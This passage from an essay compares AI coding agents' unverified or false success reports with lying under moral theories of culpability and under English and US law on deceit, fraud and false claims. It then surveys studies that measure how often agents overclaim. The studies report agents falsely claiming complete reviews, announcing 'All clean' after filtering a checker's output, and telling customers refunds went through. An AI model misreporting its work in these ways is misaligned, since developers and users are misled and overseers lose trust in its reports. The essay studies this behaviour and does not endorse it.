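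Some legal systems also have trouble with this boundary. Simons notes that German and Dutch law recognise a class of reckless people who "accept" the harmful side effects of their actions, and punish them about as severely as people who act on purpose. The term "accept" is notoriously vague, but an agent that writes "fixed" when it thinks its repair has probably failed is a fairly good candidate for this class.

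Alexander and Ferzan can accept that aims matter. Antill quotes their remark that "purpose, too, is a comparison of risk and reasons". According to Simons, they accept that a man who has sex with a woman because she doesn't consent is more culpable than one who is merely aware that she doesn't. By the same reasoning, an agent that writes "fixed" because it is false has a worse reason than one that writes it even though it is false. But if one agent lies and another skips a test, both to get their work accepted, they have the same aim, so their aims can't make the liar worse.

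### If the developer asks again

A more careful argument from intention is based on what people would do next. Antill draws it from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intending something involves not only having reasons for it but also being committed to adjusting one's plans until it happens. In the trolley case, someone who diverts the trolley towards a single bystander will be relieved if the bystander gets away. The philosopher Philippa Foot remarked that a driver who misses the bystander "does not then leap off and brain him with a crowbar". But someone who pushes a bystander into the trolley's path has to drag him back if he tries to escape, because the plan depends on his body stopping the trolley.

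The legal theorist Gideon Yaffe argues that this commitment is part of what makes an intentional killer so culpable. The killer organises his thinking around the victim's death and ignores options that would prevent it. He is also more dangerous than a careless driver, because a fence can protect people from the driver, but a determined killer will look for a way round it.

Suppose the developer replies, "Are you sure? Did you test it?" An agent determined to make the developer believe its report will say yes, and may invent a test result, while an agent that was only careless about the truth can say no and run the test. We could learn more about the agents from these answers than from their original reports, which were identical.

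Even so, the argument doesn't distinguish the 0.99 agent from the 0.7 agent as we have described them. Both want the developer to accept the work, so both have the same reason to invent a result. The agents whose claims Yang and colleagues classified withdrew them when challenged, which a determined deceiver wouldn't do. But a collection of withdrawn claims would leave out any agent that kept defending its claim.

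Antill sets out the argument from commitment in order to reject it. He agrees that people who intend harm are committed to pursuing it, but thinks defenders of the Code have looked at only one kind of change in circumstances.

### Reluctant liars

Antill imagines two people with the same goal. One hates the thought of killing but can reach the goal only by pushing somebody onto a track. The other doesn't care about killing, and the easiest route runs over a person who happens to be standing there. If we moved the victims to safety, the indifferent person would harm nobody, while the reluctant one would go after his victim. But if we opened a longer route that harmed no one, the reluctant person would take it, even at some sacrifice, while the indifferent person would stick to the old route because it is quicker. Antill calls this readiness to take the detour an "avoidance commitment" and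 argues that it can reveal more concern for the victim than the indifferent person has.

His main example compares women who killed abusive partners with Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for more than nine minutes. Many of the women believed they had no other way out, while Chauvin had many other ways to make an arrest. The law often treats the women's crime as more serious because they killed on purpose.

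A more ordinary example in Antill's earlier article involves three drivers. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that she is speeding, has no strong reason to hurry and doesn't care about the risk to others. The second also puts the chance at 50%, but is late to relieve a babysitter. The third is also late to relieve a babysitter and speeds deliberately. If relieving the babysitter is more than twice as good a reason to hurry as the first driver's, the deliberate speeder may be less culpable than the first driver. The Code would rank the deliberate speeder as the most culpable.

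In these comparisons, someone who accepts a probability P of harming another person to get a benefit they value at B can't have given the harm a weight of more than B/P, because otherwise they would have held back. If closing the task early is worth 1 unit to both payment agents, the 0.7 agent can have given the developer's loss a weight of at most 1.43, and the 0.99 agent at most 1.01, when both should have given it 100. If the agent that lied to stop the thief valued stopping him at 500, its limit is about 505, so its lie, unlike the 0.7 agent's report, is compatible with giving the developer's loss its full weight.

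But these are only upper limits. They show that the 0.7 agent cared very little about the developer, but not that the agent that fooled the thief cared a lot, since it might have lied just as readily for nothing. That is why Antill also asks what people would do if they had a better option. The 0.7 agent already had one, because it could have admitted that it hadn't tested the repair, and it didn't. The agent that fooled the thief had no such alternative. So Antill's argument may work better for reports than for killings, where we usually have to guess what the killer would have done with a better option.

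Simons gives a similar reason to doubt that knowing about a risk always makes people more culpable. One manufacturer studies the safety of a product thoroughly and wrongly judges that its benefits slightly outweigh its risks. Another skips the research because it wants to get its product to market. The first knows much more about the dangers, but Simons thinks the second is more culpable. An agent that tests its repair, misreads an ambiguous result and reports success resembles the careful manufacturer.

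The 0.7 agent can still be compared with an ordinary liar. An agent that lies only to close its task could, like the 0.7 agent, have told the truth in a few words, so it is just as callous, and it is surer that its report is false. Antill's argument undermines the claim that every lie is worse than every unverified report, but it doesn't show that the two are equally wrong when made for the same reasons.

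### Wrongs that don't depend on risk

In other theories, lying is wrong whether or not it is likely to harm anyone. Alexander and Sherwin describe several in which the wrong lies in the misuse of speech. Augustine and Aquinas held that God gave people speech to express their thoughts, so it is sinful to assert what one doesn't think, whatever the motive or effect. Kant believed that a liar throws away his own dignity as a human being, and that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Some recent philosophers argue similarly that an assertion by definition implies truth, so a liar breaks one of the rules that make assertion possible. Marsili's sincerity norm is related to these views but more moderate.

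These theories draw a line that doesn't depend on risk, but the 0.7 agent probably still counts as a liar under them. Aquinas objected to conveying in words "something other than what he thinks", and the 0.7 agent thinks that the repair has probably failed. The strict versions differ from the risk-based view mainly in holding that lying is wrong however low the stakes and however good the reasons. They would forbid even the lie that stopped the thief, and few people could accept that. Kant's explanation is also hard to apply to software, which has no human dignity to throw away.

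A more persuasive theory is that lying is wrong because of what it does to the listener's reasoning. A successful lie replaces the listener's will with the speaker's and uses the listener for the speaker's ends. On this view, people have a complaint as soon as they believe the lie, even if they lose nothing by it. This could explain why people resent lies about trivial matters, which expected loss explains badly.

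But the developer could make much the same complaint about an unverified report. The developer reads "fixed" and ships the code, thinking the repair works. In effect, the agent has decided on the developer's behalf that a 70% chance of failure is acceptable. The agent may be unsure whether its repair worked, but it knows that it has not disclosed its doubts.

Alexander and Ferzan could count control over one's own reasoning as an interest that a report can harm. Suppose that interfering with it is a harm of 20 units, on the scale where the double charges would harm the developer by 100. The lie about the spelling in a log file then rises from about 5 to about 25, so small lies become much worse, as the theory requires. The 0.99 agent's lie rises from 99 to 119 and the 0.7 agent's unverified report from 70 to 90, so the unverified report is now 76% as bad as the lie instead of 71%.

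Someone who takes autonomy seriously might object that respect can't be added up like money. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether respect for autonomy is absolute or can give way to other values, a question Alexander and Sherwin raise. If it can give way, we have to weigh it against those values, and the formula is one way to do so. Even the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, whose work they discuss, allows lying to the murderer at the door, although she concedes that no murderer could knowingly agree to it.

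Alexander and Ferzan can't simply dismiss absolute limits, because their own theory leaves room for deontological constraints. Simons reports that they call violating one "the epitome of insufficient concern", though they also wonder whether a person who does so for a very good end deserves praise as well as blame. If there were a constraint against lying, they would have grounds for treating liars as a special case, but they would have to say how it applied to speakers who are only fairly sure that their statement is false. A constraint that applied only to speakers who were certain would, oddly, treat an agent that avoided checking better than one that checked and then lied.

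### Alexander on deception

Alexander and Sherwin doubt that lying is morally different from other ways of misleading people, though many philosophers have thought it is worse. A traditional story is meant to show Saint Athanasius's ingenuity in deceiving his persecutors without lying. They meet him rowing down a river, don't recognise him, and ask where Athanasius is. He replies, "He is not far from here," and they hurry on. Kant, similarly, saw nothing wrong with packing a suitcase so that onlookers would think he was leaving town. On the view that lying is worse, someone who makes an assertion gives listeners a right to rely on it, whereas onlookers are responsible for whatever they conclude from seeing a suitcase packed.

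Alexander and Sherwin reply that people have to draw inferences from plain statements too. In their example, a friend is looking for you in a department store and phones you. They see little moral difference between lying to her that you aren't there and merely misleading her by hiding behind a pillar. They also point out that someone with three pet cats can truthfully say that there is no cat in the house, using "cat" to mean an ageing jazz musician. If lies are wrong because they interfere with a person's reasoning or wear away trust, misleading but true statements like this one are wrong for the same reason.

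If Alexander and Sherwin are right, an agent that writes "fixed" and expects the developer to conclude that somebody tested the repair has done something about as bad as falsely writing "I ran the tests". The comparison holds only if developers do read "fixed" that way, and an agent might reasonably expect an experienced developer not to.

The philosopher Jonathan Adler would disagree. He thinks that a speaker who misleads instead of lying is at least trying to avoid a lie, and that treating misleading as the lesser evil gives people an option when the truth would be destructive. That may be a good defence of tact, but it does little to excuse an agent whose only difficulty is that it hasn't run a test.

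Alexander's discussion of deception fits his theory of culpability quite well, since it focuses on what the speaker does to the listener rather than on the form of words. But he and Sherwin define deception as words or conduct *intended* to create false beliefs, so their argument removes the distinction between lying and misleading and leaves the one between deliberate and reckless deception. Alexander had argued against that second distinction three years earlier, in *Insufficient concern*, for criminal culpability in general. Together, the two arguments imply that if an agent is 70% sure it has failed and reports "fixed" without qualification, its report differs from a lie only in degree. This applies his views to a case he was not discussing.

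### What ordinary people distinguish

If knowledge and recklessness were different kinds of fault, we might expect people without legal training to notice. *Sorting Guilty Minds*, published by Francis Shen and colleagues in 2011, reports a sorting experiment that bears on this. According to Antill, a demographically diverse group of participants read several scenarios, each in five versions. In one scenario, a man called John drops wooden planks onto a bike trail and two cyclists crash. His conduct is purposeful, knowing, reckless, negligent or blameless, depending on the version. In the knowing version, John is practically certain that cyclists will get hurt, but he leaves the planks where they fell because he wants to get on with his carpentry. In the purposeful version, he is angry about the noise that cyclists make and drops the planks to injure some of them.

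Participants repeatedly reversed their ranking of knowing and reckless people from one scenario to the next. In some scenarios, they rated both as more culpable, on average, than purposeful people. They sometimes rated a negligent person as worse than either a knowing or a reckless one, and nearly as bad as a purposeful one. These ratings look much messier than the finding that people can tell purposeful conduct from knowing conduct, but the two are compatible because someone can sort two cases into the correct categories and still disagree with the Code about which is worse.

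Other researchers have found similar patterns. Antill cites studies by Laurence Severance and colleagues (1992) and Justin Levinson (2005), as well as *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), by Matthew Ginther, Shen, Simons and others. Participants in the 2014 study again had trouble ranking mental states in the order that the Code prescribes.

There are at least three explanations. Shen and colleagues suggested that people struggle to tell knowledge from recklessness, though Antill notes that they softened this claim after further testing. Janice Nadler and Mary-Hunter McDonnell suggest that people who dislike a character want to punish him, and unknowingly judge his state of mind to fit. Antill thinks that many participants may have been reasoning well, because the two versions of John differ in their reasons as well as their states of mind. A participant might find revenge on noisy cyclists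 easier to understand than injuring innocent people to save a moment of carpentry, and so blame the knowing John more.

Antill's criticism applies equally to results that seem to favour the Code. Participants who blamed the purposeful John more might have been reacting to his spite, which Alexander and Ferzan would count as a bad reason. So we can't tell from the experiment whether purpose adds anything to reasons, which is what they and Simons disagree about. To find out, researchers would have to hold the reason fixed and vary the probability, as Simons does with Kim and Larry, or hold the probability fixed and vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

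The results for knowledge and recklessness give little support to the risk-based view either. They count against the idea that ordinary people see knowledge as a distinct and worse fault. But if two people act for the same reason and one thinks harm is much more likely, Alexander and Ferzan's formula also makes that person more culpable. If participants in a well-controlled experiment still saw no difference in culpability between taking a 70% risk and taking a 99% risk, their judgments would conflict with both the Code and the formula.

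In 2017, Iris Vilares and colleagues looked for the distinction in the people who act rather than in those who judge them. They scanned participants' brains as they decided whether to carry a suitcase that might contain contraband. Sometimes the participants knew that it did, and sometimes they knew only that there was a risk. A machine-learning program could predict from the scans, with high accuracy, which situation a participant was in, although its success depended on the size of the risk and how much information the participant had about it.

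This is evidence that knowing something and suspecting it are different states, which Alexander and Ferzan never denied. Their theory depends on people having different degrees of confidence, and a brain might well respond differently to a 20% risk and a 60% risk too. Detecting a difference between two states of mind doesn't show how much worse it is to act in one than in the other. A scan could help establish that a courier was certain about what was in his suitcase, but we would still have to decide how much his certainty added to his blame.

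## How the law treats reckless false statements

In several areas of English and American law, someone who recklessly makes a false statement is liable in the same way as a liar, even if they didn't know it was false. These rules apply to people and companies, and nobody can sue or prosecute a program. To apply them to the payment reports, we have to imagine the three agents as human contractors with the same credences and reasons.

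### Speakers who don't believe what they say

The leading English case on deceit, the civil wrong of causing someone loss by fraud, is *Derry v Peek* (1889). An Act of Parliament allowed a Plymouth tramway company to run its carriages by steam if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented. The directors told investors that the company had the right to use steam, without mentioning the condition. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused consent for most of the line, and the company failed. The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their statement, but the House of Lords reversed its decision.

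Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He thought the reckless speaker was one example of a speaker who doesn't believe the statement, so the test is whether the speaker honestly believed it. The directors honestly believed their statement. They had known about the condition, but it apparently hadn't occurred to them that leaving it out mattered.

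Sincere but careless speakers therefore escape liability for deceit. Lord Bramwell thought that believing something without reasonable grounds was not a moral failing, but Herschell said that careless speakers may be blameworthy and that Parliament could make them liable. According to LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*, Parliament responded with the Directors Liability Act 1890, but the decision is still good law on deceit.

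A speaker's grounds for a claimed belief still matter as evidence. If the belief had no reasonable basis, a court may conclude that the speaker never held it. Herschell added that he would consider someone who had "purposely abstained from inquiring" just as fraudulent as someone who knew the statement was false.

He also explained why speakers without a belief belong with liars. Anyone who makes a statement for other people to act on knows they will assume that the speaker believes it. A speaker who doesn't believe it therefore knowingly misrepresents their own state of mind. The 0.7 agent is unsure whether its repair works, but it knows that it doesn't believe the repair works, and by saying "The bug is fixed" it implies that it does believe this. On this argument, a reckless falsehood is like a lie because it includes a lie about what the speaker believes. Alexander and Ferzan compare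 the two for a different reason, which is that both impose risks.

Similarly, under the *Model Penal Code*, a witness commits perjury by making a false and material statement under oath that the witness "does not believe" to be true. The Code carefully defines knowledge and recklessness elsewhere but uses neither word here. A witness who swears that a car was red with no idea what colour it was commits perjury if it was blue, but a witness who sincerely but carelessly remembers a red car does not. This rule is close to Shiffrin's broad view of lying.

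The Code also gives witnesses a defence if they retract a false statement during the same proceeding, before the falsehood has substantially affected the case and before it is clear that someone will expose it. An agent that corrected its report of "fixed" before the developer relied on it would be in a similar position.

### Speakers who know they might be wrong

Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a speaker who knows that a statement "is, or might be, untrue or misleading" meets the knowledge requirement, even without disbelieving it. The speaker must also act dishonestly and intend to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss, in money or other property. Without these further requirements, the section would cover almost anyone who says something uncertain, including the 0.05 agent. A contractor who writes "fixed"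 to collect a fee could meet the intent requirement, but one who only wants to go home probably wouldn't.

The official notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* describe a test of dishonesty that partly depended on whether defendants realised that honest people would think them dishonest. English courts have since dropped that part and now establish what the defendant believed about the facts, then judge the conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people. Alexander and Ferzan similarly combine the actor's own estimate of the risk with an objective judgment of the choice.

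*Fraud Act 2006*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, explains that the offence is complete even if nobody gains or loses anything. The offence also fits the risk-based view better than deceit does, because Peek could sue for deceit only if he had suffered a loss. The Act covers statements submitted to a machine, so a contractor could commit fraud by reporting "success" to a program that no human supervises. People who never realise that their statement might be untrue do not commit the offence, however careless they are.

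The United States has a comparable civil rule for people who claim money from the federal government. Under the False Claims Act (*False claims* in the U.S. Code), a person acts "knowingly" if they actually know that information is false, deliberately remain ignorant of whether it is true, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. In all three cases, the person owes a civil penalty plus three times the government's loss.

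The Supreme Court considered these definitions in 2023, in a case against the pharmacy chains SuperValu and Safeway. Several government health programmes barred pharmacies from charging more than their "usual and customary" price for a drug. Whistleblowers accused the chains of reporting full retail prices while offering customers discounts. An appeals court ruled for the chains because someone could reasonably have read the phrase to mean retail prices, regardless of what the chains themselves believed.

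The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Elberg's *Supreme Court maintains focus on defendant's subjective beliefs in False Claims Act cases* quotes Justice Clarence Thomas as writing that the false claims "might have been a forgivable mistake" if the chains had honestly read the phrase that way. The chains couldn't rely on a mistake that only other people might have made. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023) notes that the Court based its ruling partly on the traditional law of fraud. The ruling matches Alexander and Ferzan's conclusion about the man with the bowling ball.

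According to a passage quoted by Velligan, the chains could be liable if they knew that their prices were wrong, if they were aware of a substantial risk that the prices were wrong and intentionally avoided finding out, or if they were aware of "a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and submitted the claims anyway.

At the hearing, Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked about a company that chooses a "really aggressive" reading of a rule but still thinks it reasonable. Elberg reports that the Court did not answer him. The Court also did not decide whether someone can be reckless under the Act by failing to notice an obvious risk. An honest mistake is normally a defence, but it might not be if the person was extremely careless.

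One clause of the U.S. Code provision describes something very like an unverified report. People who certify that property has arrived for the government's use "without completely knowing" that the receipt is accurate are liable, but only if they intend to defraud the government. Like Parliament in the *Fraud Act*, Congress combined a very low threshold for doubt with a demanding intent requirement. It is mainly the intent requirement that separates fraudsters from people who sign for a delivery without counting the boxes.

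### Speakers with serious doubts

American libel law protects speakers more. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that public officials can win damages for false statements about their official conduct only by proving "actual malice", which means knowing that the statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The term doesn't refer to spite. The newspaper had published an advertisement without checking it against stories in its own files. The Court didn't consider this reckless, because the staff had relied on the good reputation of many of the people listed as sponsors.

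Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court explained what recklessness requires in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). A political candidate had read a union member's sworn answers on television, including a false accusation against a deputy sheriff. The candidate had not checked the accusation with people at the union office who might have known the facts. The Court held that a speaker is reckless only if he "entertained serious doubts" about the truth of the statement, and that failing to investigate does not prove such doubts.

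The judges conceded that people might say their test puts "a premium on ignorance". They accepted this drawback because they thought a stricter rule would make people afraid to discuss officials' conduct. Justice Abe Fortas dissented. He thought the candidate had a duty to check the accusation, and that an honest check would have protected him even if it was false.

Speakers can't escape liability simply by testifying that they believed what they said. A jury may disbelieve someone who made a story up, relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or repeated something wildly improbable. Herschell similarly treated a speaker's grounds for a statement as evidence of whether the speaker believed it.

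English libel law draws a similar line when it gives speakers special protection. In a passage from *Horrocks v Lowe* reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service, Lord Diplock says the law treats someone who recklessly publishes a false statement "as if he knew it to be false". But people who arrive at a sincere belief carelessly, impulsively or irrationally keep their protection.

### Offences that require knowledge

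Some criminal statutes distinguish reckless speakers from knowing ones. Suppose a contractor bills a US agency for a repair and says that it works, but thinks it has probably failed. Under the False Claims Act, the contractor may owe three times the agency's loss, just as if it had known the repair had failed. But the federal crime of making a false claim, which carries up to five years in prison, requires "knowing" that the claim is false. Another federal offence, making false statements to the government, requires the speaker to act "knowingly and willfully". Theft by deception under the *Model Penal Code* requires the thief to create or reinforce the false impression purposely.

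The doctrine of wilful blindness blurs the line between knowledge and recklessness. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court described wilfully blind people as those who believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning of it. The 0.7 agent might count as wilfully blind if it skipped the test because it didn't want to know the result. If it skipped the test only to finish sooner, it would probably count as reckless.

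Statutes that cover both knowing and reckless false statements often set the same penalties for both. Under the Crown Prosecution Service guidance, the maximum sentence for fraud is ten years, whether the speaker knew that the statement was untrue or only that it might be. Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce triple damages to double if the defendant reports the violation within 30 days and cooperates, but not because the defendant was less sure that the claim was false.

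Judges can sentence a reckless speaker more lightly than a liar even when both have committed the same offence, because a maximum sentence leaves room for shorter ones. The Sentencing Council's fraud guideline for England and Wales lists limited awareness of the extent of the fraud as a sign of lesser culpability. That factor seems best suited to people with a small role in somebody else's scheme, but a judge could take a similar view of the 0.7 agent.

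### The payment reports under each rule

The 0.99 agent is aware enough of the falsehood to meet every test in the table. The other two agents get different results.

| Rule | Required state of mind | 0.7 agent | 0.05 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | No honest belief in the statement | Meets it | Does not |
| Perjury in the *Model Penal Code* | No belief that the statement is true | Meets it | Does not |
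| *Fraud Act*, section 2 | Knows the statement might be untrue, is dishonest, and intends a gain or loss | Meets it if dishonest and seeking money | Knows it might be untrue, but is probably not dishonest |
| False Claims Act | At least aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Meets it | Unclear |
| Actual malice | At least serious doubts | Meets it | Does not |
| Criminal false claims | Knows the claim is false | Probably does not, unless wilfully blind | Does not |

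The tests' results would differ more for an agent that was 40% sure its repair had failed. It would have serious doubts and would know that "fixed" might be untrue. But it might still believe, on balance, that the repair had worked, which could be enough to defeat a claim of deceit.

The bigger disagreement with the risk-based view is about stakes. Under Alexander and Ferzan's formula, the unchecked backup report was worse than the lie about the payment routine. Yet the backup agent believes its report, so it has not committed deceit and could not commit perjury by repeating the claim under oath. How much the listener could lose doesn't matter under the tests that depend on belief. It can matter under the False Claims Act test, since a large possible loss makes a small risk harder to justify.

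### Equal liability and equal blame

The 0.7 agent and the 0.99 agent would often be liable under the same rule. They could still differ in how much they are to blame, because a rule of liability only sets a minimum, which they may exceed by different amounts.

Civil courts also have a reason, largely unrelated to blame, to award the same damages. Damages for deceit compensate the victim, and Peek would have lost the same money whether the directors had lied or merely not cared what was true. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, even someone who was not fraudulent can be liable as if they had been when their false statement persuades another person to make a contract, unless they prove that they had reasonable grounds to believe it. In 1991, the Court of Appeal held that they owe damages on the same basis as a fraudster. An honest but careless seller can therefore owe the same damages as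 a swindler despite being less to blame, so equal damages don't show equal blame.

Difficulty of proof is another reason to treat reckless speakers like liars. A court can't observe how confident a speaker was. If people who were 70% sure that their statement was false faced much less liability than people who were 99% sure, liars would have a strong reason to claim that they had been only 70% sure. A rule that excused speakers who didn't know their statements were false would also encourage them not to check. Alexander and Sherwin suggest more generally that the burdens of regulation may help explain why legal rules on deception differ from moral ones.

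Liability for libel can depend heavily on the interests of people other than the publisher. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states have a greater interest in compensating private individuals for damage to their reputations than in compensating public officials. States can therefore hold publishers liable for careless falsehoods about private individuals without proof of actual malice. Someone who publishes the same false accusation about a senator and a plumber, with the same carelessness, may have to compensate only the plumber.

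Some of the judges, however, were making moral claims. In *Derry v Peek*, Bramwell called a man who makes statements without regard for their truth "a rogue", and Herschell's comparison between a liar and someone who purposely avoids inquiry was about fraud, not just damages. Their remarks partly support the idea that reckless falsehoods can be as bad as lies. But Herschell also held that once someone has proved fraud, the speaker's motive is immaterial. Alexander and Ferzan could not accept that as a rule about blame, since reasons are half of their formula.

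The law of false claims can produce the opposite ranking from risk-based theories. At SuperValu's trial in March 2025, the jury found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims but had caused the government no loss, so SuperValu won (Lindsay, Yoon and colleagues, *The Verdict Is In*, 2025). The judge later refused the whistleblowers a new trial (Bloomberg Law, *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers' Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case*, 2025). A merely reckless company whose false claims did cost the government money could have owed triple damages. On the risk-based view, the lack of any loss would not have made SuperValu less culpable.

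### Whose state of mind counts

A person who sues over a false statement by an AI system must sue the company behind it. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company. One of her reasons was that OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors and had warned users about them, so no jury could find actual malice. The journalist had also doubted the claim from the start and disproved it within 90 minutes, and Walters admitted that it hadn't harmed him.

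In Lambert's account, the finding about malice concerned what OpenAI had known and done, not how confident ChatGPT was. This fits *Sullivan*, where the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a newspaper did not "know" an advertisement was false just because its files contained stories that might have contradicted it. The plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for the advertisement had the required state of mind.

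Suppose the 0.7 agent's working notes recorded a 70% chance of failure, but nobody at the company that made the agent read them. By the same reasoning, the notes would be good evidence of what the agent expected, but they would not show that anyone at the company doubted the report. A customer who had to prove recklessness would need other evidence, such as messages in which staff discussed how often their agents claimed success without checking.

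## What AI agents believed when they reported success

On Alexander and Ferzan's view, the blame for a false report depends on how likely the agent thought failure was. We could stipulate that probability for the payment agents, but for real agents we have to infer it. Records of what agents did are the best place to start, because they show which reports were wrong and what information the agents had when they wrote them.

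### Reports compared with records

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review collections of between 100 and 519 files. The tasks included auditing the security of a billing service and checking a set of mathematical proofs before sign-off. Every collection fit within the models' context windows, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room.

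Their test, OverclaimBench, counts a file as covered if just one line unique to that file has entered the agent's context, the text a model has available when it writes. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs by twelve models. The instructions asked them to explain how they had scoped the review, which gave them an obvious place to admit the gap, but they did so in only 19.6% of the incomplete runs. In 52.8% they falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both outcomes misleading, for a total of 80.4%. The rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

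Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, repeats a similar story from outside the laboratory, told by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user gave Anthropic's coding agent 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that it had done all 80, but it had opened only 11.

Smyth and colleagues made their tasks demanding because easier ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring ordinary work. Besides classifying withdrawn claims, they randomly sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions, whether or not the user had complained. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports, and most of those contained more than one.

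A claim could count as unfaithful either by contradicting the agent's records or by going beyond them. One withdrawn claim contradicted the records by stating that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when the directory showed 10. Another went beyond them. The agent had filtered a code-checking tool's output so that it saw only a line giving the number of files checked, and then announced "All clean." A claim that goes beyond the records may turn out to be true, so 37.24% isn't the rate of *false* reports. But this kind of claim matters most here, because an unverified report goes beyond the agent's records by definition.

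In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents on tasks whose outcome a program could check. In simulated customer-service conversations, agents from eight model families failed 1,730 times. They claimed success in 36% of these failures, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one. They admitted the problem in 44%, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani also studied older coding agents, including some built on GPT-4o, that handled tasks such as email, payments and shopping. These agents finished by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and the entry was "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs that had one. Advani left out agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished, because such an entry isn't evidence of how an agent assessed its work.

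In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven models would report problems that made their tasks impossible. The problems were broken tools, irrelevant files and requests for documents that didn't exist. On average, the agents gave an answer without reporting the failure in 62.5% of runs with a broken reading tool and 60.7% of runs with a nonexistent document.

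AI companies now look for the same behaviour in their own models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 system cards, the safety reports published with new models, and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its card for GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 seems to record a large improvement. According to Digital Applied (2026), the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs on OverclaimBench, so a model can do well on one test of honest reporting and badly on another.

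OpenAI's attempt at a remedy also had a limited effect. The company found that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and attributed this to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but Smyth and colleagues found them misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

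### Why a record doesn't settle the matter

Smyth and colleagues say an agent overclaims when evidence in its own context contradicts its final response. They chose this definition because it requires no guess about intent. But it can't be used to determine what the agent believed, because an agent can have a record in its context without taking account of it.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and recorded every line an agent would need to read to find each one. When all of those lines had entered an agent's context, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, it may have noticed the defect but left it out of a one-page brief. But in a separate test with a single faulty proof, agents that approved the proof restated the bad step correctly, as if the file had contained that version, and said they had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and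 colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in front of them.

In their work on detecting unfaithful claims, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, each report together with the records that existed before the agent wrote it. The model caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when it was only asked to find them, and 87% when it was also told what kinds of discrepancy to look for. So the records were usually enough to expose the claim, but without guidance a strong model still missed two in five, even though it was looking for errors. An agent that is busy finishing a task could easily miss more.

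An unread file is especially weak evidence that an agent knew its report was false. A failed download leaves an error message in the context, but skipping a file doesn't. To realise that it has missed 3 of 240 files, the agent has to compare the full list with the files it opened.

This excuse applies to only some of the agents. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. An agent that missed a few files may have lost count, but one that read so little should have some idea that it isn't finished. Either many of these agents knew their claims were false, or their claims depended little on any estimate of how much they had read.

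Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways that training could have produced the behaviour. Graders may have rewarded reports for looking complete, so that admitting a gap lowered the score. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough that the models always did the work they reported. A model could then have learned to say it had finished without learning to say so only when it had. If the second explanation is right, "I reviewed every file" is closer to a standard sign-off than to an expression of belief, and it may not reflect any credence to which the risk-based view could apply.

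Delegation makes an agent's beliefs harder to work out. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to pass parts of the review to subagents (helper agents) or prohibited it. Agents that had to delegate covered 97.3% of the files on average, compared with 86.9% for those that could not, and falsely claimed a complete review in 16.3% of runs, compared with 34.5%. But among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports was higher with delegation, at 93.8% compared with 80.7%. The lead agent may see only what its helpers send back. If a helper wrongly says that it has read its share of the files and the lead agent believes it, the lead agent's false report is a sincere mistake. But most of the increase came from agents not mentioning the gap, which they might do whether or not they knew about it.

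### What agents say about their chances

Asking an agent is the most direct way to find out how confident it is. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and asked for the probability that each attempt would succeed, both at several points during the work and after it was finished. In one version of the final question, they told the model to look for bugs before answering. The last column of the table is calculated from the average drops in confidence they report.

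| Model | Actual success | Estimate three-quarters of the way through | Estimate for finished work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 47% | 73% | about 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 67% | 77% | about 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 17% | 61% | about 47% |

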